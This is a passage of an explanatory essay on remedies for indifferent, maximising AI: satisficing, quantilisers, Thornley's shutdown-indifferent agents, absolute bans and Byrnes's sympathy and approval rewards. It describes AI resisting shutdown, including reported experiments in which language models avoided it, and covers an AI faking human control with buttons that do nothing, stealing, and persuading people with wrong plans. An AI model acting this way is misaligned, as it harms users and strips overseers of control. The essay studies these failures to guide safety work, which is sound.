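
The first two results would also be hard to recognise. A system that learned only from checkable tasks might fail to exploit people because it knew nothing about them. It would be evidence against Byrnes only if it understood people well enough to use them and chose not to. In the second case, researchers could not read the model's reasoning, which is what revealed the blackmailers' motives. They would have to judge the model's concern from its behaviour, which a ruthless model could fake, or by examining the network's internals.

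## Is it safer to weaken the maximising or to add the concern?

If powerful AI is dangerous because it searches too hard for the best outcome, developers could make it search less hard or limit what it may choose. But they need to make it care about people if the danger comes from its indifference to them, as Byrnes argues. We can test both remedies on the machine described earlier, which tries to make a man happy. It scores his dinners at 60 per cent, a better job at 80 per cent and drugging him at 99 per cent, and when it considers 5,000 plans it almost always drugs him.

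### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people usually decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard, rather than look for the best one. He called this satisficing. For example, someone selling a house may set a price and accept the first offer that reaches it, without working out what every possible buyer would pay.

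Suppose the machine accepts the first plan that scores at least 75 per cent. One plan in a thousand drugs the man, and suppose another 20 find him a better job. If the machine considers plans in random order, it will drug him one time in 21, or about 5 per cent of the time. If we raise the standard to 90 per cent, only the drugging plans pass, so it drugs him every time. In both cases, drugging him doesn't count against a plan, so an indifferent satisficer is safe only if nearly all the plans that meet its standard are harmless. This is more likely for easy tasks than for demanding ones.

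A satisficer may also turn itself into a maximiser. Armstrong argued in 2011 that this is an easy way for a satisficer able to rewrite itself to meet its standard. Suppose a machine accepts any plan that it expects to yield at least nine paperclips. A maximiser in its place would expect to make at least as many paperclips as a satisficer would. So if the machine can meet its standard at all, "become a maximiser" will usually meet it too, unless the change takes too many resources or other agents punish it. The machine's rule gives it no reason to reject that plan or to prefer it to other acceptable plans, so Armstrong's argument shows only that a satisficer might become a maximiser.

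Putting the limit into the goal does not solve the problem. A machine that maximises the probability of having ten paperclips may count them again to raise that probability from 99 to 99.9 per cent, then build a fortress around them to reach 99.99 per cent.

### Sampling from what a trusted person might do

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a quantiliser. It starts from a distribution of actions that we trust, such as the actions a sensible person might take if given the task. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to their original probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the person. The smaller q is, the more it behaves like a maximiser choosing among things the person might do.

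Suppose q is 0.01. The quantiliser discards 99 per cent of the distribution, so each action it keeps becomes up to 100 times as likely as before. No action's probability can rise by more than that. If p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and c(a) is the harm it does (never less than zero), then

expected harm ≤ Σ (p(a) ÷ q) × c(a) = (1 ÷ q) × the person's expected harm.

With q = 0.01, the quantiliser does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the person would. This guarantee holds for every kind of harm, including kinds the designers never thought of, so nobody has to define harm to get it.

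The guarantee depends on the distribution from which the plans are drawn. If a person asked to make the man happy would drug him one time in a million, the quantiliser will do so at most one time in 10,000. If we instead use the machine's own random plans, one in a thousand of which drugs him, the chance is 10 per cent, because the drugging plans score highest and all survive the cut. Small risks also add up. If each decision carries a risk of one in 10,000, the chance that the machine drugs somebody over a thousand independent decisions is almost 10 per cent.

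The same arithmetic limits how much good a quantiliser can do. If a person has a one-in-a-billion chance of inventing a new scientific paradigm, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. Lowering q raises the limits on success and harm by the same factor. Suppose the quality of the person's plans follows a bell curve. The top 1 per cent of plans are on average 2.7 standard deviations better than the person's average plan, and the top 0.01 per cent are 4.0 better. Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore improves the average result by 1.3 standard deviations but multiplies the permitted harm by 100. A quantiliser could be very good at work that people sometimes do well, but Byrnes is worried about AI that can do things people cannot.

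### Not caring how long it runs

Another approach is to make sure that people can switch a dangerous AI off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard. Roughly, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press. Agents that distinguish between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. And the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

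If an agent with complete preferences is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, adding a single paperclip to the long one is enough to make it resist shutdown. Thornley proposes giving up completeness. He would train the agent to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Developers could do this by giving the agent less reward when it repeatedly chooses the same length, while preventing it from remembering its earlier choices. It would then learn to vary the length at random.

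Thornley proves that, given some further assumptions, such an agent will never give anything up to change how long it is likely to run. The main assumption is that it won't give anything up to shift the odds between things it has no preference between. For example, if a wheel decides which flavour of free ice cream you get, and you have no preference between any of the flavours, you won't pay the seller to bias the wheel.

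Thornley's example is an agent that wants only paperclips and can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of resources on resisting it:

| | Allows shutdown | Resists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a short run | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips in a short run | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips in a long run | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and only 1.2 from allowing it. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip whether the run is short or long, so the agent allows it.

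This agent still wants as many paperclips as possible in a run of any given length, and it gives no weight to anyone's welfare. Thornley's proposal leaves the agent's search as strong as before but removes a motive for fighting the people in charge. The agent behaves like someone who might save for her old age but wouldn't pay for a bodyguard, because she is certain that nothing she does can affect when she will die.

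She might also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working, with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, or $2 by stealing, with a 99 per cent chance. If it is still running afterwards, it earns another $100. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. But the agent steals, because $2 is better than $1 if it is shut down and $102 is better than $101 if it isn't. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and train it to avoid theft. That works for a theft of $2, but not for harm that nobody can undo.

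In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls this kind of loss a "safety tax". He discusses experiments in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents learned to vary the length of the game and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length. But if a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, an ordinary agent always prolongs the game and gets 100, while an agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5. Thorstad says Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness omits this loss.

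Thornley does not expect capable agents to choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because every real-world action leaves some chance that the agent is shut down early and some chance that it runs for longer. On his account, the tax outside the grid would mostly come from recklessness like the theft.

Thorstad also doubts that this sacrifice is necessary. Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, and Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about people's preferences would treat it as a reason to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. He says the dog does not always do what he wants, but it will not harm him.

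He reports some support for this from language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a set of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told them to comply, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later found that three leading models completely stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down, so much of the resistance may have come from confusion about the task. But the test involved no serious harm to anyone, so it does not show how a model would respond if the stakes were higher.

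A ruthless sociopath would also understand the request. It would learn that people expect it to harm them, and it would not mind. Thorstad replies that anyone who assumes such indifference has to defend the assumption. That is fair, and Byrnes tries to defend it. If Byrnes succeeds, Thornley's proposal becomes more useful, because it was designed for agents that may not care what we want.

### Forbidding some actions

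Developers could also rule out certain actions. Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* for training AI systems never to do things like killing large numbers of people, whatever good might come of it. Suppose we think there is a one-in-ten chance that an AI will want to kill millions because something has gone wrong with it, and a one-in-a-million chance that it will want to for reasons we would accept. If it proposes to kill millions, the odds that something has gone wrong are 100,000 to one. A ban would therefore almost never stop the AI from doing something we wanted.

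A ban could also help with the off switch. An AI of the kind Barrington describes may prefer that nobody presses the button, but it has duties not to interfere and to comply, so its designers don't have to make it exactly indifferent to being switched off.

Risk makes absolute bans difficult to write. If an AI may not take any risk of killing someone, it can't drive to the shops. If it must avoid only certain death, it may take a 99 per cent risk. Barrington proposes rounding the expected harm. Suppose the AI rounds expected deaths to the nearest tenth and chooses the option with the fewest, using other benefits only to break ties. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian rounds to zero, so the AI may drive. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people is 1,000 expected deaths, so the AI would avoid it if it had a safer option. But a hundred separate actions that each carry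 a 1 per cent chance of killing someone all round to zero, although together they have a 63 per cent chance of killing at least one person. Barrington suggests tightening the rounding as the agent takes more risks, which would matter for an AI that makes millions of decisions.

An agent with this rule does not maximise expected utility. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is in position, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. If Ronnie knew which chamber was in position, he would not pull in either case. Since he doesn't know, he expects 0.01 deaths from his own act, rounds this to zero, and pulls to protect the others. These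 choices break the independence axiom, but Barrington argues that this need not make an agent irrational or push it towards becoming a maximiser.

Bans also have loopholes. Barrington acknowledges that an AI forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they killed themselves. In our example, a ban on drugs would not help the man much if the machine's next-best plan was to lock him in a room with his favourite films.

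In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro makes a broader objection to giving an AI a deontological morality, which judges acts by duties and prohibitions. The objection is that an AI could faithfully follow a respectable moral theory and still be dangerous. For example, some philosophers think having children is wrong because every life contains suffering to which the child never consented. An AI with a strict rule against imposing harm might agree and try to prevent all births.

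D'Alessandro adds that we could trust such an AI's judgement only if its rules were correct, its training had instilled them, it could apply them, and it could approximate them where applying them directly was impossible. If we were 90 per cent sure of each condition, and the four were independent, we would be only 66 per cent sure of them all. He therefore puts safety before morality when the two conflict and the stakes are catastrophic, partly because we can relax a precaution later but cannot undo extinction. His objection is weaker against a short list of banned acts than against a complete moral theory, because designers can choose the list for safety, though a short list also leaves more ways to get round it.

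### Scoring each plan twice

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes leaves open how his machine should combine its score for paperclips with its score for human control. Suppose it is choosing between these plans:

| Plan | Paperclips | Human control | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run an ordinary factory | 60 | 90 | 75 | 5,400 |
| Take over the country | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
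| Take over, but leave people with buttons that do nothing | 900 | 95 | 497.5 | 85,500 |

Averaging the scores favours an open takeover, while multiplying them rules that out but favours the sham. The sham gets 95 for control because the machine has learned to associate control with people pressing buttons, and no way of combining the scores can correct a mistake in one of them.

As with the drugging plans, a longer search is more likely to find a sham like this. The machine's concern about human control doesn't weaken, but the machine gets better at finding plans that its concept of control misclassifies.

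Byrnes suggests that the machine could learn the concept "humans remain in control" from books and videos, much as people do. It could then detect when a plan leads to a situation so strange that the ideas making up the concept no longer fit together, and either lower the plan's score or ask a person. He says that this does not settle the question. He is also unsure that this is the right concept, and suggests that "I'm being helpful" or "I'm behaving in a way that my programmers intended" might be worth adding.

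Byrnes warns that an AI asked to bring about whatever its overseer would want might resist shutdown, kill the overseer, take his brain apart to find out exactly what he preferred, and then create that future.

### Rewards modelled on sympathy and approval

Byrnes has since worked on how a machine could come to care. In *Reward Function Design*, he proposes that the brain rewards social behaviour partly by reading its own internal states, using a crude form of interpretability. He is looking for a similar reward function for AI.

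In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers adapting two human drives for AI. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you, and Byrnes believes it leads people to want to be liked, take pride in their virtues and adopt social norms. He would leave out the corresponding drives towards enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights.

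Byrnes expects that an AI with only Sympathy Reward would still be ruthless. It would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. In the formula G + λW, the weight λ would be positive, but the machine's measure of welfare, W, would count only pleasure. Suppose people living as they please get 6 units of pleasure, and people on drips get 10. Setting up the drips takes 3 units from the machine's own goal. The two options then score:

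- leave people alone: 6λ
- put them on drips: 10λ − 3

The machine chooses the drips if λ is above 0.75. A machine with a λ of 0.5 would leave people alone, and so would an indifferent one, at least in this choice. If the measure of welfare is wrong, giving it more weight can make the machine more dangerous.

Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would counteract this by making the AI respect what people want and take pride in being honest and helpful, but he worries that it may not carry over from humans to machines. The AI might care as little about people as most of us do about bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Its desires about outcomes might also outweigh its pride in behaving well.

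Another worry is that decency may depend on the chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being found out and feeling ashamed. An ASI might be so much more capable than everyone else that it would see no chance of being found out. But Byrnes points out that people can be motivated by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Someone who wants to live up to a cartoon hero's standards cannot get what she wants by brainwashing him, because he doesn't exist. Byrnes has gone back and forth on whether this is a real problem. In a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he wrote that he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work on a human-level AI, but no proof that it can't.

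Byrnes has therefore proposed which drives to start from and how they might work in the brain. Nobody yet has a reward function that would reliably make a machine care, and the brain-like AI he has in mind does not exist, so a candidate can't be tested on it.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it relies on | What it costs in capability | Support so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Nearly all acceptable plans are harmless | The machine misses better plans | People often choose this way |
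| Quantilising | A distribution of actions that seldom do harm | The machine rarely does what the trusted person almost never would | A proof of the limit on harm |
| No preference about length | Training instils the gaps, and resisting shutdown costs something | The machine may risk shutdown for a small gain | Proofs and experiments on small grids |
| Prohibitions | A list of bans without serious loopholes | The machine gives up the rare cases where a banned act would be right | A formal model of how to treat risk |
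| Added concern | A sound measure of welfare, and training that makes the machine value it | The machine gives up some of its own goal | Most people care about others |

The first four remedies can leave λ at zero. Their advantage is that they need a less complete account of what is good for people, or none. It is easier to observe how sensible people deliver parcels than to define welfare correctly, so for ordinary work a quantiliser looks safer than a maximiser with an untested concern for others. This advantage disappears when nobody has done the task before, because there is no trusted distribution to copy. Developers who wanted more from the machine would also be tempted to lower q or raise the satisficer's standard, and the machine's indifference would then matter more.

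Adding concern doesn't have to limit the search. With the right target, a stronger search finds the man a better job. An agent with this concern makes fewer paperclips, as Byrnes concedes, but the main difficulty is getting the target right.

The remedies can also support each other. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful, and a machine's concern for people leads it to reject nine-tenths of the harmful ones. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 and this concern will choose a harmful plan at most about one time in 100,000, instead of one in 10,000. Suppose instead that a maximiser has the same concern, and the harmful plans it overlooks score higher than anything else. If it considers 50 million plans, it will choose one of them more than 99 per cent of the time. Imperfect concern therefore reduces the risk by a much larger proportion in a machine that searches mildly.

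Developers might hope to use a mild but indifferent AI to work out how to build one that cares. Byrnes doubts that a ruthless AI could help with this. If its goal is to please people with its answer, it will try to convince them, and he notes that people already find incorrect plans for AI safety convincing. A quantiliser trained on human experts' proposals would at least draw on sincere attempts. But if more than one in a hundred of those proposals is convincing but wrong, the upper limit on the quantiliser's chance of producing such a plan is above 100 per cent for q = 0.01, so the limit provides no guarantee.
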